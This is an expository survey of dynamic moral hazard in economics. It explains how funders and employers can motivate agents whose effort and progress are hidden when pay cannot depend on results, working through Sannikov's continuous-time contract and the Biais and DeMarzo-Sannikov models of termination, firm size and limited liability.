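# Dynamic moral hazard when only the agent sees progress and pay cannot depend on results

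## The problem: hidden effort, hidden progress and no performance pay

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between people who have different information. In its simplest setting, a principal funds a task and an agent carries it out. Moral hazard, or hidden action, arises when the principal cannot see the agent's effort, so the agent works only if it is in his own interest. The problem becomes dynamic when the task takes long enough for the principal to respond along the way by changing the agent's pay or by extending or stopping the funding.

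The usual remedy for hidden effort is to pay for results, but this helps little when only the agent knows how far the project has progressed and his pay cannot depend on what he achieves. Many organisations that fund research are roughly in this position. Few published models include hidden effort, hidden progress and fixed pay together. Most of what economists know about the combination comes from models that omit at least one of these features, and the choice of which to omit matters.

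### A grant with three frictions

Suppose a foundation gives a biochemist $300,000 over three years to develop a drug candidate. He must first find a compound that blocks a certain enzyme in a test tube, and then show that the compound works in mice. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, put the median grant at large American research universities at the same sum and term. They also quote the economists Azoulay and Li, who define grants as "upfront payments for the delivery of incompletely specified and non-contractable R&D output". The funder pays first and cannot write the result into the contract.

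The biochemist draws the same salary whatever he finds. The director of the foundation's programme, the principal, cannot judge from the biochemist's notebooks whether a promising compound is real. The biochemist could also spend the grant on a pet project that the foundation never approved. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) uses this example to explain what shirking means in its model. The biochemist's yearly gain from diverting the grant is the diversion benefit, φ.

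If the director could observe his effort and his progress, she would fund him only while he worked, and for as long as the project was worth its cost. Economists call this outcome the first best.

If only his effort is hidden, the director cannot tell whether he neglected the search or was unlucky when a year passes without a compound. She can still promise him a bonus when the compound turns up and another when the mice recover. In *Optimal Project Management* (2026), everyone likewise sees the project's progress, only the agent sees his effort, and the contract ties his pay to progress.

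When progress is hidden as well as effort, a bonus for finding the compound depends only on the biochemist's report, so it also rewards a false claim of success. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had encountered false reports, though this doesn't show how common such reports are. The biochemist may also be tempted to hide a real success if announcing it would end a comfortable grant early.

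Hidden effort and private progress are harder to deal with together than apart, because the agent's effort affects the progress that only he sees. Kwon (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Moral Hazard*, describes a developer who sees a product's progress while the principal sees only a noisy signal, such as the sales of a trial version. Suppose the biochemist idles through the first year. The director believes he worked and so thinks there is a fair chance that a compound exists, but the biochemist knows there is none. He can exploit the director's mistaken belief with a false report, then idle again. A contract that would stop an honest reporter from idling, and a hard worker from lying, may still fail to stop someone from doing both. Kwon stresses that the principal has to guard against such deviations over several periods.

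Private progress differs from adverse selection, in which one party knows something relevant before signing. The biochemist and the director start out equally ignorant of when a compound will appear, and he learns more than she does only as the work proceeds. Some economists use "adverse selection" more broadly. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, divide private information into hidden action and hidden knowledge, and treat "adverse selection" as another name for hidden knowledge. Kwon also applies "adverse selection" to things the agent learns after signing.

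The last friction is that the director cannot use contingent payments, meaning payments that depend on results or reports. She cannot pay a bonus for the mouse result, even if that result is public and undisputed. She also cannot buy an honest report, for instance by paying the biochemist to admit that he has found nothing. Apart from the director's funding decisions, his only reason to finish the project is his own stake in it, S, which includes the publication, the reputation and perhaps the satisfaction of having made a useful drug. Green and Taylor set this stake to zero, so in their model every reward for success comes from the principal. A model without performance pay normally has to assume a positive stake.

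### No fines, a fixed salary, no transfers

Three restrictions on pay look similar but have quite different consequences, as a small example in the style of Laffont and Martimort shows. In a single year, a researcher succeeds with probability 60% if he works and 20% if he does not. Working costs him the equivalent of $10,000, and he cares only about his average income, not about risk.

With no restriction on pay, the sponsor can give the agent $20,000 for success and fine him $5,000 for failure, a difference of $25,000. Working raises his chance of success by 40 percentage points, so it earns him $10,000 more on average, just enough to make him willing to work. His average pay when he works is also $10,000, so the sponsor spends no more than she would if she could watch him.

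Limited liability rules out the fine, because the agent cannot owe anything. The gap between pay for success and pay for failure must still be $25,000, so the sponsor now pays $25,000 for success and nothing for failure. An agent who works earns $15,000 on average, which is $5,000 more than his effort costs him. Economists call this excess a rent. The sponsor must pay more for effort but can still induce it, since limited liability does not cap rewards. Curello and Sinander's model in *Screening for breakthroughs* (2020) has this kind of restriction. It allows any payment to the agent but limits payments from him.

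A fixed salary removes the gap. Whatever its level, the researcher receives it whether or not he works, and saves $10,000 by not working. Over several years, though, the sponsor can still make the length of the job depend on results, and a researcher who earns more than he could elsewhere has a reason to avoid dismissal. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) studies an employer in this position, who pays a fixed wage, chooses how to monitor effort and relies on the threat of dismissal.

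If there are no transfers at all, that incentive is also unavailable. Suppose the biochemist's university pays him from its own budget and the foundation supplies only equipment and materials. If the foundation ends the grant, he loses his experiments but his income doesn't change.

Actual grant rules fall between these cases. *Compensation—personal services*, a section of the eCFR, the United States' online code of federal regulations, limits what a university can charge a federal grant for a professor's time to the matching share of the professor's base salary, with narrow exceptions. The grant therefore pays something close to a fixed salary. The university can still reward the professor from other funds, and the same section allows incentive pay for employees on grounds such as cost reduction or efficient performance, if the parties agreed on it beforehand or an established plan provides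 for it.

### What the sponsor still controls

The director still controls how long the funding lasts. She can set a hard deadline, a fixed date when the money ends. She can also set a soft deadline, after which the funding may end at random unless the agent reports progress. The termination rate, σ, is the chance per unit of time that she stops the project. She also controls the project's scale, including the number of assistants, the size of the laboratory and whether the second year brings as much money as the first. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, single out staged grants, which release the money in parts, as an effective way to promote its productive use.

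The director may also have a say in later decisions that the agent cares about, such as which project he takes up next or whether the foundation adopts his method. She can promise to decide in his favour.

Myers and Tham studied how strongly researchers respond to the terms of a grant by asking a national sample of American professors what they would do with hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Differences of around 15 to 30%, which real funders might consider, changed the probability of choosing a given strategy, such as taking on riskier projects, by only one or two percentage points. On average, the professors would give up about $50,000 for a grant that lasted a year longer. Because the grants were imagined and ran their full term whatever happened, these answers are weak evidence on funding that stops early when no progress appears, the instrument that matters most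 when pay is fixed.

### Random progress in continuous time

Most of the models use continuous time rather than separate periods, largely for mathematical convenience. Sannikov (2007), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*, explains that with separate periods a contract consists of cumbersome functions that turn each period's result into new pay and new promises. In continuous time it is enough to describe how the promises drift and how strongly they respond to news, and the best contract can be found by solving an ordinary differential equation.

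Models of this problem mainly use two random processes. A Poisson process describes events that arrive suddenly. While the biochemist works, a breakthrough arrives at rate λ, so its probability in a short interval of length dt is λ dt, however long he has already been trying. The average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of a breakthrough within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). If λ is 0.5 per year, he waits two years on average for the compound. A researcher who works without a break still has a 61% chance of having nothing after one year and a 22% chance of having nothing after three, so a lack of results doesn't prove that he shirked. The event can also be a bad one, such as an accident or a large loss, which careful work makes rarer.

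Brownian motion describes a quantity that moves all the time, with small random steps in both directions. Sannikov writes the change in total output X as

dX = A dt + σ dZ

where A is the agent's effort, Z is the random part, and σ (here the size of the noise, unrelated to the termination rate) is a constant. Effort sets the drift, or average direction. Over t years the noise has a standard deviation of σ√t. If effort adds 10 units a year and σ is 20, a hard-working agent still has about a 31% chance of ending the first year below where he started. A principal who watches X learns something about effort at every moment and is certain of it at none.

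### Continuation value and the condition for effort

When an agent decides whether to work today, he considers how each choice affects his future. His continuation value, also called promised utility, is the utility he expects from now on, counting pay, the benefits of any shirking he plans, his stake in success and the cost of his effort. In Sannikov's model, this number alone describes the state of the contract at any moment. One number is not enough when progress is private, because a biochemist who has the compound has a different continuation value under the same contract from one who does not have it, and the director does not know which of them she is dealing with.

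The rule for effort follows from comparing two ways of spending a short interval dt. Write U for his continuation value if no success has arrived, and U⁺ for his value just after a success, including any payment. Suppose that without work success never comes. Working then brings success with probability λ dt, and with it a gain of U⁺ − U. Shirking brings φ dt for certain. He works if

λ (U⁺ − U) ≥ φ

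or in words, if the gain from success, times the rate at which work brings it, is at least the benefit of shirking. Green and Taylor derive the condition for a cash reward, but it holds wherever the gain comes from. A contract is incentive compatible when the agent does best by working and reporting as it asks, and this inequality is the part of that requirement that concerns work.

Suppose λ is 0.5 per year, diversion is worth $20,000 a year to the biochemist, and he could earn the same salary elsewhere, so his salary can be ignored. Success must then leave him at least $40,000 better off than U. Generous funding therefore has a drawback, because it raises U. With two years of guaranteed money left, he can count on $40,000 from diversion alone, so a success that ended the grant would have to be worth at least $80,000 to him. On a fixed salary, that value can come only from his stake in the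 project or from something the director does for him afterwards.

### How binding the promises are

All of this assumes that the biochemist believes what the director says about the future. Under full commitment, the director can bind herself at the start to everything in the contract, including steps she will later regret. According to Laffont and Martimort, this requires that a court enforce the agreement perfectly and that the parties can neither rewrite nor break it.

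A weaker assumption is that the contract holds unless both sides agree to change it. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, observe that the law generally works this way, since courts rarely stop two parties from replacing an old contract with a new one. They give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and everyone would be happier without the test. Pupils who expect her to cancel it do not study. The director's deadline has the same weakness. If it arrives with no compound and the search is still worth funding, she and the biochemist would both like to extend it, and if he expects an extension, he no longer fears the deadline. A contract is renegotiation-proof when the two would never both want to replace it later. Dewatripont and Maskin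 argue that where the parties can write complete contracts, the freedom to renegotiate can only hurt them, because they could have put any useful change into the original.

If the director cannot commit, she can also break a promise without the researcher's consent. Suppose she promises him another year of funding if he honestly reports that he has found nothing. Once he reports this, she may prefer to stop funding him. A contract that can be changed only by mutual agreement would protect him, because he would never agree to that. Without such a contract, he has good reason not to tell her that he has found nothing.

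Soft deadlines are especially hard to commit to. A director who has promised to end the project with a certain probability each month can instead never end it, or end it at once, and claim that the draw came out that way. Laffont and Martimort note that a court could detect the breach only statistically, after watching many such contracts, and that this difficulty has led many economists to avoid random contracts.

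## Sannikov's contract when results are public and pay can vary

In Sannikov's 2008 model, only the agent's effort is hidden. The principal and the agent both see the results as they arrive, and she can tie his pay to them in any way she likes and commit fully to the contract. The model is a useful benchmark because it isolates the loss caused by hidden effort, and because most later models borrow its method.

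Think of a salesman whose employer counts every sale. Total output again follows dX = A dt + σ dZ (in this section σ never means the termination rate), and the employer sees X but not his effort, A. She pays him an amount C at each moment, which can depend on everything that X has done so far but cannot be negative. He cannot save, so he consumes what she pays him. Pay of c gives him utility u(c), with u(0) = 0, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Effort of a costs him h(a) in the same units. Both parties discount the future at rate r, and their payoffs are

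agent: E[ r ∫ e^(−rt) (u(C) − h(A)) dt ]

principal: E[ r ∫ e^(−rt) (A − C) dt ]

The r in front of each integral only sets the scale, so that a steady utility of 0.5 for ever has a value of 0.5. The principal cares about her average profit, not risk. The agent dislikes risk, so pay that varies with luck costs her more than a steady salary he would like equally well. In the one-year example with the researcher and his sponsor, incentives were expensive only because she could not fine him. Here the agent's dislike of risk also makes them expensive.

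### How the agent's continuation value moves

Sannikov's method is to follow the agent's continuation value, W, and to write the whole contract in terms of it. To see how W changes, take the agent's total utility from the contract, as he would estimate it at time t. It consists of what he has already received and what he still expects:

V = r ∫₀ᵗ e^(−rs) (u(C) − h(A)) ds + e^(−rt) W

This is an estimate of a single lifetime total, so it can change only when there is news. If he could predict that his estimate would rise next month, he would raise it now. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.) The only news is the part of output that effort does not explain, dX − A dt. A standard theorem on Brownian motion then implies that V must move in proportion to this surprise:

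dV = r e^(−rt) Y (dX − A dt)

Y is the sensitivity of the agent's value to output, and the principal chooses it when she writes the contract. Differentiating the definition of V gives a second expression for dV, and setting the two equal gives the law of motion of W:

dW = r (W − u(C) + h(A)) dt + r Y (dX − A dt)

The first term treats W like a debt the principal owes the agent. It grows at the interest rate r and shrinks as she gives him utility, net of the disutility of his effort. If r is 0.1, W is 0.5 and his current net utility is 0.3, the debt grows by 0.02 a year. Low pay now therefore means higher promises later. The second term raises the debt after good surprises and lowers it after bad ones.

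### Why the sensitivity must equal the marginal cost of effort

Suppose the agent considers an effort level a′ for a short time instead of the one the contract recommends. His choice changes only the average direction of X. Each unit of effort adds one unit to expected output and so adds rY to the expected growth of W, while the effort costs him r h(a′). He therefore picks the a′ that makes

Y a′ − h(a′)

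as large as possible. If effort can take any value in a range and h is smooth, he chooses a positive effort a only if Y = h′(a), the marginal cost of effort. With a smaller Y he would work less than the principal asks, and with a larger one he would work more. This is the same comparison as the condition λ (U⁺ − U) ≥ φ for breakthroughs, with a steady flow of small surprises in place of one large success.

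The condition concerns a brief deviation, but Sannikov proves that it also rules out every longer and more elaborate one, because W depends on the path of output and not on how hard the agent worked to produce it. A salesman who loafed through March has a lower W in April if sales fell, but he faces the same trade-off between effort and reward as a colleague who worked hard and had the same sales. His past effort gives him no private information that matters to his current choice. The argument does not extend to private progress, because the biochemist who idled for a year knows that he has no compound and the director doesn't know this.

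### The principal's equation

Let F(W) be the highest profit the principal can make while owing the agent W. At each moment she chooses his pay c and his effort a, and with them the future path of W. The best choices satisfy

rF(W) = max over a > 0 and c of { r(a − c) + r(W − u(c) + h(a)) F′(W) + ½ r²σ² h′(a)² F″(W) }

The left side is the return that the relationship has to yield, as if F were the price of an asset. The first term on the right is current profit, output less pay. The second is the predictable change in W multiplied by F′(W), the effect on profit of owing the agent slightly more. The last term is the cost of risk. To motivate effort a, the principal must let W fluctuate with a variance of r²σ²h′(a)² per unit of time. Because F is concave (F″ is negative), her average profit over a good and a bad outcome is lower than her profit at the midpoint. More effort and noisier output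 both increase this cost. As r approaches zero, the cost disappears relative to the other terms, and Sannikov shows that profit then approaches the first best.

The equation also determines pay. The principal can give the agent utility through cash today, at a marginal cost of 1/u′(c), or through promises, at a marginal cost of −F′(W). If she pays him anything today, the two marginal costs must be equal. She pays him nothing when providing utility through promises costs less at the margin than providing it through even the first dollar of pay.

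An equation of this kind has many solutions, and the conditions at the two ends of the range pick out the right one. At the lower end F(0) = 0, because an agent to whom she owes nothing receives no pay and does no work. At the upper end the principal retires the agent on a constant pension, which delivers W at a cost of c, where u(c) = W. Write F₀(W) = −c for her profit from doing this. At the retirement point, which Sannikov calls W_gp, both the value and the slope must match:

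F(W_gp) = F₀(W_gp) and F′(W_gp) = F₀′(W_gp)

If the slopes differed, she could do better by retiring him slightly earlier or later. She finds F by trying different slopes at zero and keeping the steepest one for which the curve still touches F₀.

This method remains standard. *Backward SDE characterization of the finite horizon Principal-Agent problem* (2026) describes it as a reduction, not a complete solution. The method replaces a search over every possible contract with a control problem that still has to be solved. Sannikov's version is manageable because it reduces to a single ordinary differential equation in one variable.

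### A worked example

Sannikov solves the case u(c) = √c, h(a) = 0.5a² + 0.4a, r = 0.1 and σ = 1. A pension worth W to the agent costs the principal W², so F₀(W) = −W². The marginal cost of effort is a + 0.4, so even the smallest effort requires a sensitivity of at least 0.4.

Putting these functions into the principal's equation gives simple rules for pay and effort. Pay is zero while F′ is positive, and (F′/2)² after that. Effort is

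a = 1 / (−F′ − 0.1F″) − 0.4

Solving the equation numerically gives roughly the following picture.

| Agent's continuation value W | Pay | Effort | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | the relationship ends |
| just above 0 | none | 0.8 | probation |
| 0.08 | none | 0.6 | probation |
| 0.13 | begins | 0.65 | the principal's profit peaks, at about 0.13 |
| just below 0.9 | about 0.8 | 0.1 | the last stage of employment |
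| 0.9 and above | constant pension | none | retirement |

Sannikov calls the range without pay the probationary interval, where the agent works only for the promise of future pay. Withholding his pay makes W grow as fast as possible, which moves it away from the point where the relationship ends.

Effort can both fall and rise as W increases, because W affects two of the principal's costs in opposite ways. Compensating the agent for his effort costs her more as W rises, which favors less effort. Risk costs her most when W is near zero, because a run of bad luck could end a profitable relationship. This cost falls as W moves away from zero, which favors more effort. In the example, effort falls as W rises, recovers slightly as pay begins, and then declines until retirement.

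Sannikov also simulates a population of identical agents who each start with the largest W at which the principal still breaks even. Most end up with the pension. Over time, the agents' incomes spread out and their average effort falls. The differences in income come entirely from luck, since all the agents follow the same contract and put in the effort it specifies.

### Why employment ends at both extremes

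The principal has no choice about the lower end. The agent can guarantee himself at least zero by doing nothing, because she cannot fine him, so W cannot be negative. If W is zero, all his future pay must be zero, because any chance of being paid would give him a positive value even if he did nothing. He then has no pay to gain from good results or lose after bad ones, so he stops working.

Ending the relationship at this point is wasteful. In the example, both sides would gain if the principal forgave the agent's bad record and restarted him at W = 0.13, where she would expect a profit and he would expect positive utility. The threat of termination works only because she has committed not to do this, so the contract is not renegotiation-proof.

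The principal chooses to retire the agent at the upper end because compensating him for effort takes more money as he grows wealthier, which economists call an income effect. When his pay is c, giving him one more unit of utility costs her 2√c. The first bit of effort lowers his utility by 0.4 units for each unit of output, so compensating him for it costs her 0.8√c. Once √c passes 1.25, this is more than the output is worth. She retires him earlier, when √c is about 0.9, because she also has to compensate him for risk. Sannikov shows that retiring him for good is more profitable than letting him rest for a while and then go back to work. He also notes that the upper end can disappear if the agent has no income effect, as in a model of a manager who can divert his firm's cash.

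Possamaï and Touzi (2020), in *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?*, identify gaps in Sannikov's proof and show that the pension at the upper end is less general than his paper suggests. It never appears if the first bit of effort is no burden to the agent, a case that Sannikov's assumptions exclude, or if it is too great a burden. With Sannikov's own numbers, their calculations do produce a pension. They also prove that the first-best contract never has a phase of work followed by a paid retirement, so the pension is a consequence of hidden effort.

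### When one number is enough

W can replace the whole history of the relationship. Suppose that after some history the principal swaps the rest of the contract for a different one with the same W. The agent is equally well off, so his reasons for working up to that point do not change. She can therefore choose whichever continuation earns her the most, and the best one depends only on W. A salesman who recovered from two terrible years can have the same W as one who was mediocre throughout, and the principal then treats the two identically.

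This argument requires that the principal can work out W herself, so she must know how the agent values the rest of the contract, including his cost of effort. *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection* (2026) points out that Sannikov's method takes this cost as known, and studies a principal who does not know it and must offer everyone the same contract.

Hidden savings cause a different problem. In Sannikov's contract, the marginal cost of paying the agent, 1/u′(c), has no predictable trend while his pay is positive. In the example, the same is therefore true of √c. Suppose √c is 0.5 today and will be 0.4 or 0.6 later, with equal probability. An extra dollar is worth 1/(2√c) to the agent, which is 1 today and either 1.25 or 0.83 later. The later value averages 1.04, so he would like to save some of his pay. If he can save secretly, his savings protect him against bad results and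 so weaken his incentive to avoid them.

The principal cannot solve this by removing the agent's wish to save and then checking separately that he is willing to work. Sannikov describes an agent who can only work or not work. If a contract makes him just willing to work and just willing not to save, he gains by shirking and saving together. Kwon's developer, who can idle and then misreport, raises the same problem. Two agents with the same record of output now get different values from the same contract if one has secret savings, so W no longer describes both.

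In Williams (2008), *On Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems in Continuous Time*, the agent's actions may affect a state that only he sees, such as his savings. The contract must then track both his promised utility and the value to him of having slightly more of the hidden state. For savings, this value is the marginal utility of his consumption. The contract must keep both variables consistent with what the principal asks him to do.

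These requirements are necessary but not always sufficient. Williams proves that they are sufficient if the agent's problem is concave in effort, consumption and the hidden state together, which roughly means that the agent never gains more from combining several deviations than the separate deviations suggest. This condition fails when the agent can save in secret. Williams therefore computes a contract as if the requirements were sufficient, then checks that the agent would not want to depart from it.

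He carries this out for one case, in which both parties have exponential utility and wealth does not affect the agent's willingness to work. The second variable then stays in a fixed proportion to the first, so one number is again enough. Hidden savings still make effort more expensive to induce. In his computed example, when output is very noisy, hidden effort alone distorts the agent's work about as much as an income tax of more than 30%, and hidden savings raise this to roughly 40%. The contract's simplicity depends on the exponential form, so contracts in other cases may not be as simple.

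A marginal value can describe savings, which vary smoothly, but not the stage of a project, because the biochemist either has a compound or has none. Williams mentions another approach, due to the economists Doepke and Townsend, which keeps a separate promised utility for every possible value of the hidden state. For a two-stage project this means a pair of promised values, as in Green and Taylor's model. The approach needs fewer assumptions, but the number of deviations to check grows quickly with the number of hidden states.

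### What a fixed wage changes

The law of motion still holds if the principal has to pay a fixed wage, but she loses her main means of controlling W. Take the functions from the example and a wage of 0.25, which gives the agent a utility of 0.5 for as long as he has the job. Suppose he gets nothing after dismissal. To induce an effort of 0.2, which costs him 0.1, the principal needs a sensitivity of 0.6, and W follows

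dW = 0.1 (W − 0.4) dt + 0.06 (dX − 0.2 dt)

If output falls one unit (one standard deviation) short of expectations over a year, W falls by about 0.06. Under Sannikov's contract, the principal could lower W by cutting present and future pay. With a fixed wage, a lower W can only mean that the agent expects to lose his job sooner or to work harder while he has it. If neither his job nor the effort the principal asks of him depends on output, the sensitivity of W to output is zero and he does not work at all.

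The value 0.4 is what he would get by working at this pace for ever with no risk of dismissal. W tends to fall when it is below 0.4, because the wage more than covers what the principal owes him, and she must dismiss him if it reaches zero. When W is above 0.4, it tends to rise, because she owes him more than he would get by working at this pace for ever. She can make up the difference only by letting him do less.

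The wage also caps W at 0.5, the value of keeping the job for life without working. An agent who reaches that point has nothing more to gain, so she cannot get him to work. The upper end was her choice when pay could vary, but now it too is forced on her. She can keep him below it by letting him idle for a time at full pay, which uses up part of what she owes him, whereas with variable pay she could have given him a raise.

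A good outside option raises the lower end of the range of W. If the agent could get a utility of 0.1 elsewhere, W could move only between 0.1 and 0.5. For the biochemist whose university pays his salary, the range may be very narrow.

Promotion extends the range of W at the top. In Sannikov's extension of the model, the principal can train the agent for a post in which his effort produces more. The prospect of promotion then replaces the pension as the reward for a high W. Sannikov finds that, at the same level of pay, the agent works harder when the principal can promote or replace him, and less hard when he has better outside options. He derives these results for variable pay, but promotion can also reward an agent on a fixed pay scale if the higher post pays more or is more pleasant.

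Evidence from one company suggests that such long-term rewards can be a poor substitute for pay based on results. Sannikov cites a study by the economist Edward Lazear of Safelite, an American firm that installs car windscreens. Until the firm introduced piece rates, its installers' only incentives were the prospects of dismissal and promotion. Productivity rose by 44% after the change. Sannikov suggests that dismissal and promotion may have mattered little in that job, and contrasts it with junior academic jobs, where contracts contain no significant piece rate. Installed windscreens are easy to count, so the figure is weak evidence about work whose results are hard to measure.

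The threat of dismissal also depends on the principal's commitment. Under Sannikov's contract she dismisses the agent only when W reaches zero, even if she would like to do it earlier. Kuvalekar and Lipnowski (2020), in *Job Insecurity*, study a firm that pays a fixed wage, is unsure how well the worker suits the job, and cannot promise to keep him as bad news accumulates. The firm sees what he does, so effort is not hidden, but he protects himself by acting in ways that slow the firm's learning about him, which makes him less productive.

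## Biais and coauthors: closing or shrinking the firm when the agent cannot be fined

A principal who pays a fixed wage has to motivate the agent mainly by threatening his job. In two models by Bruno Biais and his coauthors, she may need the same threat even when she can pay him as much as she likes, because she cannot fine him. Both models assume full commitment and a risk-neutral agent. Risk neutrality removes the extra cost of risky pay in Sannikov's model, so limited liability becomes the main obstacle.

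In the first model, only the agent sees the firm's cash flow, and he can steal from it. *Dynamic Security Design* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2007) solves this model with separate periods and then lets the periods shrink. *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous‐Time Agency Model* (DeMarzo and Sannikov, 2006) reaches the same contract directly in continuous time. In the second model, everyone sees the losses, which are rare and large, but only the agent knows how carefully he works to prevent them.

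### An entrepreneur who can pocket the takings

An entrepreneur's project earns μ a year on average but loses money in bad spells. He has little wealth, so investors cover the losses, but they cannot see the takings. If he conceals a dollar, he can consume a share κ of it, and the rest is lost in hiding it. In a one-period arrangement where concealment cost little, investors would not fund him even if the project cost nothing to start. A longer relationship lets them reward honesty with the future of the project.

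Suppose that each quarter brings in either nothing or $100,000, with equal probability, and that κ is 0.6. Hiding a good quarter gives the entrepreneur $60,000. Reporting it must therefore leave him at least $60,000 better off, in pay and promises together, than reporting a bad quarter. If he can keep everything he hides (κ = 1), his pay and promises together must rise by a dollar for every dollar he reports.

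The investors choose the smallest gap that works. The good and bad outcomes must average out to what they already owe him. Interest aside, a good quarter therefore adds $30,000 to his continuation value and a bad one takes $30,000 away. In continuous time, his continuation value W follows

dW = ρW dt + κ (dR − μ dt) − dI

where ρ is his discount rate, dR is the cash he reports and dI is his pay. DeMarzo and Sannikov prove that he reports honestly if and only if W responds to each reported dollar by at least κ. A stronger response would also keep him honest, but larger swings in W would bring the firm closer to closure, so the best contract uses exactly κ.

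The entrepreneur's takings each quarter are independent of earlier quarters, so a theft in March gives him no secret knowledge about June, and W alone still describes the contract. The biochemist's private information lasts, as it does in a model by the economist Alexei Tchistyi that DeMarzo and Sannikov mention. In that model, the firm switches between good and bad states that only the agent sees. Tchistyi's solution is a credit line whose interest rate rises as the firm borrows more.

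Unlike Sannikov's contract, this one still works when the entrepreneur can save secretly. A reported dollar is worth κ to him whenever he reports it, and private savings earn less than his discount rate, so he has no reason to delay reporting.

The same contract also works when the investors see the cash flow but not the entrepreneur's effort, if shirking lowers the cash flow at a fixed rate and gives him κ for every dollar lost. DeMarzo and Sannikov note that the investors never gain by letting him steal, but they may prefer to let him shirk at times, because his value then does not have to depend on risky results.

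### When dividends start, and what happens when cash runs out

The entrepreneur is less patient than the investors, who discount at the lower rate r. Postponing his pay is therefore costly, but it also has a benefit, since a high W can absorb more bad results before the firm has to close. The investors pay him nothing until W reaches a threshold W* at which

rF(W*) + ρW* = μ

where F is the value of the investors' share. The left side is the yearly return that the two parties require on their claims, and the right side is what the project earns on average. Suppose that μ is $1 million, r is 5%, ρ is 8% and W* is $5 million. The entrepreneur requires $400,000 a year. The remaining $600,000 is exactly the return that the investors require on a share worth $12 million. Any good result that would push W above W* goes to him in cash instead.

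Because the agent is less patient than the principal, dividends start while closure is still possible, and the firm eventually closes. If both were equally patient, they would postpone the agent's pay until the firm was permanently safe from closure.

When W is low, limited liability can prevent the investors from imposing the full penalty for a bad report. Suppose that W for the entrepreneur with the quarterly takings has fallen to $20,000 after several bad reports. Another bad report should cost him $30,000, but he has only $20,000 to lose. If the investors raised W to $30,000, they would weaken the penalty for the earlier bad reports, and he would have had less reason to be honest when he made them.

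They can instead close the firm with probability one third and otherwise raise the agent's value to $30,000, which gives him $20,000 on average. Or they can shrink the firm to two thirds of its size for certain. He then has only two thirds as much to steal, so a bad report needs to cost him only $20,000. Biais and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent if the takings and the temptation shrink in proportion to the firm.

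Shorter periods make each surprise smaller and narrow the range of W in which the investors need either method. In continuous time this range vanishes. The firm runs at full size until W reaches what the entrepreneur could get elsewhere, here taken to be zero, and then closes. The decision to close depends only on his reports, so nobody has to trust the investors to carry out a lottery honestly.

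Ordinary securities can implement the contract. In Biais and colleagues' version, the entrepreneur holds a share κ of the firm's stock, which he may not sell, and the firm keeps a cash reserve in a bank account that the investors can check. The reserve moves in step with W. The firm starts paying dividends when the reserve reaches a target and closes when the reserve is empty. The entrepreneur gains nothing by stealing, because a stolen dollar gives him κ dollars, the same as he would get if the firm paid it out as a dividend.

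DeMarzo and Sannikov use a credit line instead of a cash reserve. The firm borrows to cover losses, repays out of profits and defaults if it exceeds its limit. The entrepreneur could draw all the remaining credit, pay it out as a dividend and walk away. The contract sets the limit and the firm's other debt so that doing so would earn him W, the same as running the firm honestly.

Closure is wasteful because the project is still profitable when it closes. In *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026), the contract has a fixed end date, but a bad shock early on can still push the agent's value down to the point of inefficient termination.

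### The smallest penalty that prevents carelessness

*Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) studies a manager who can make rare disasters less likely by working carefully but cannot prevent them all. One example of such a disaster is the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas refinery, after which an investigating panel faulted the company's leadership on process safety.

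The firm has size K, which starts at 1, and earns μK a year before losses. Losses arrive at rate λ while the agent works and λ + Δλ while he shirks, and each costs the principal CK. Shirking gives the agent a private benefit worth φK a year, such as the time and effort he saves by skipping safety checks, but he diverts no money. The benefit grows with the firm because there is more to neglect. The principal can shrink the firm at any time, but the part she closes is worth nothing. She can also expand it by at most a proportion γ a year, at a cost of c per unit added.

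If the principal could observe the agent's care, she would start the firm at full size and expand it as fast as possible forever. She would also pay the agent everything at the start, because he is less patient than she is.

When his care is hidden, a loss has to hurt him. Let H be the amount by which a loss lowers his continuation value. Over a short interval dt, shirking gives him φK dt. It also raises the probability of a loss by Δλ dt, which costs him Δλ H dt on average. He therefore works if

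Δλ H ≥ φK

or equivalently

H ≥ bK, where b = φ/Δλ

The condition for breakthroughs, λ(U⁺ − U) ≥ φ, has the same form, with a gain from success in place of a penalty for a loss. If shirking is worth $20,000 a year in a full-size firm and causes two extra losses per decade (Δλ = 0.2), each loss must cost the agent at least $100,000.

The damage C does not appear in the formula, so a loss of $100 million requires no larger penalty than a loss of $1 million if shirking is equally tempting and adds equally to the risk. The penalty has to be large when shirking barely raises the loss rate, because shirking then adds little to the agent's risk of being penalized.

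The principal again chooses the smallest penalty that keeps the agent careful. Some losses occur even when he is careful, so she has to compensate him for the expected penalties. While no loss occurs and she is not paying him, W grows at a rate of ρW + λbK a year.

### Shrinking the firm to fit the penalty

The agent cannot lose more than he has, so W must always be at least bK. This must still hold just after a loss, in case another follows at once. A loss lowers W to W − bK, so the firm's new size K′ must satisfy

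bK′ ≤ W − bK

Let the agent's value per unit of size be w = W/K. If w is at least 2b when a loss occurs, the firm can keep its size. If w is between b and 2b, the principal has to cut the firm to a fraction (w − b)/b of its former size. The agent gains less from neglecting a smaller firm, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter him, and his remaining value just covers that penalty.

The principal shrinks the firm no more than she has to, because every part of it is profitable. Biais and colleagues note that closing the whole firm with a suitable probability after a loss would be worth the same to her, which matters for a project that cannot run at half size.

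Under either method, the punishment comes without warning, whereas with Brownian cash flows everyone can watch the reserve run down. The exact solution requires profits and the agent's temptation to be proportional to the firm's size, but the need to shrink does not.

### When the firm grows and when the agent is paid

Expanding the firm increases both profits and the agent's temptation to shirk, so the principal expands only when the agent has enough to lose. The best contract has two thresholds for w. Above the lower one, the firm expands as fast as it can. At the higher one, the principal starts paying the agent a steady wage, which keeps w constant and stops at the next loss.

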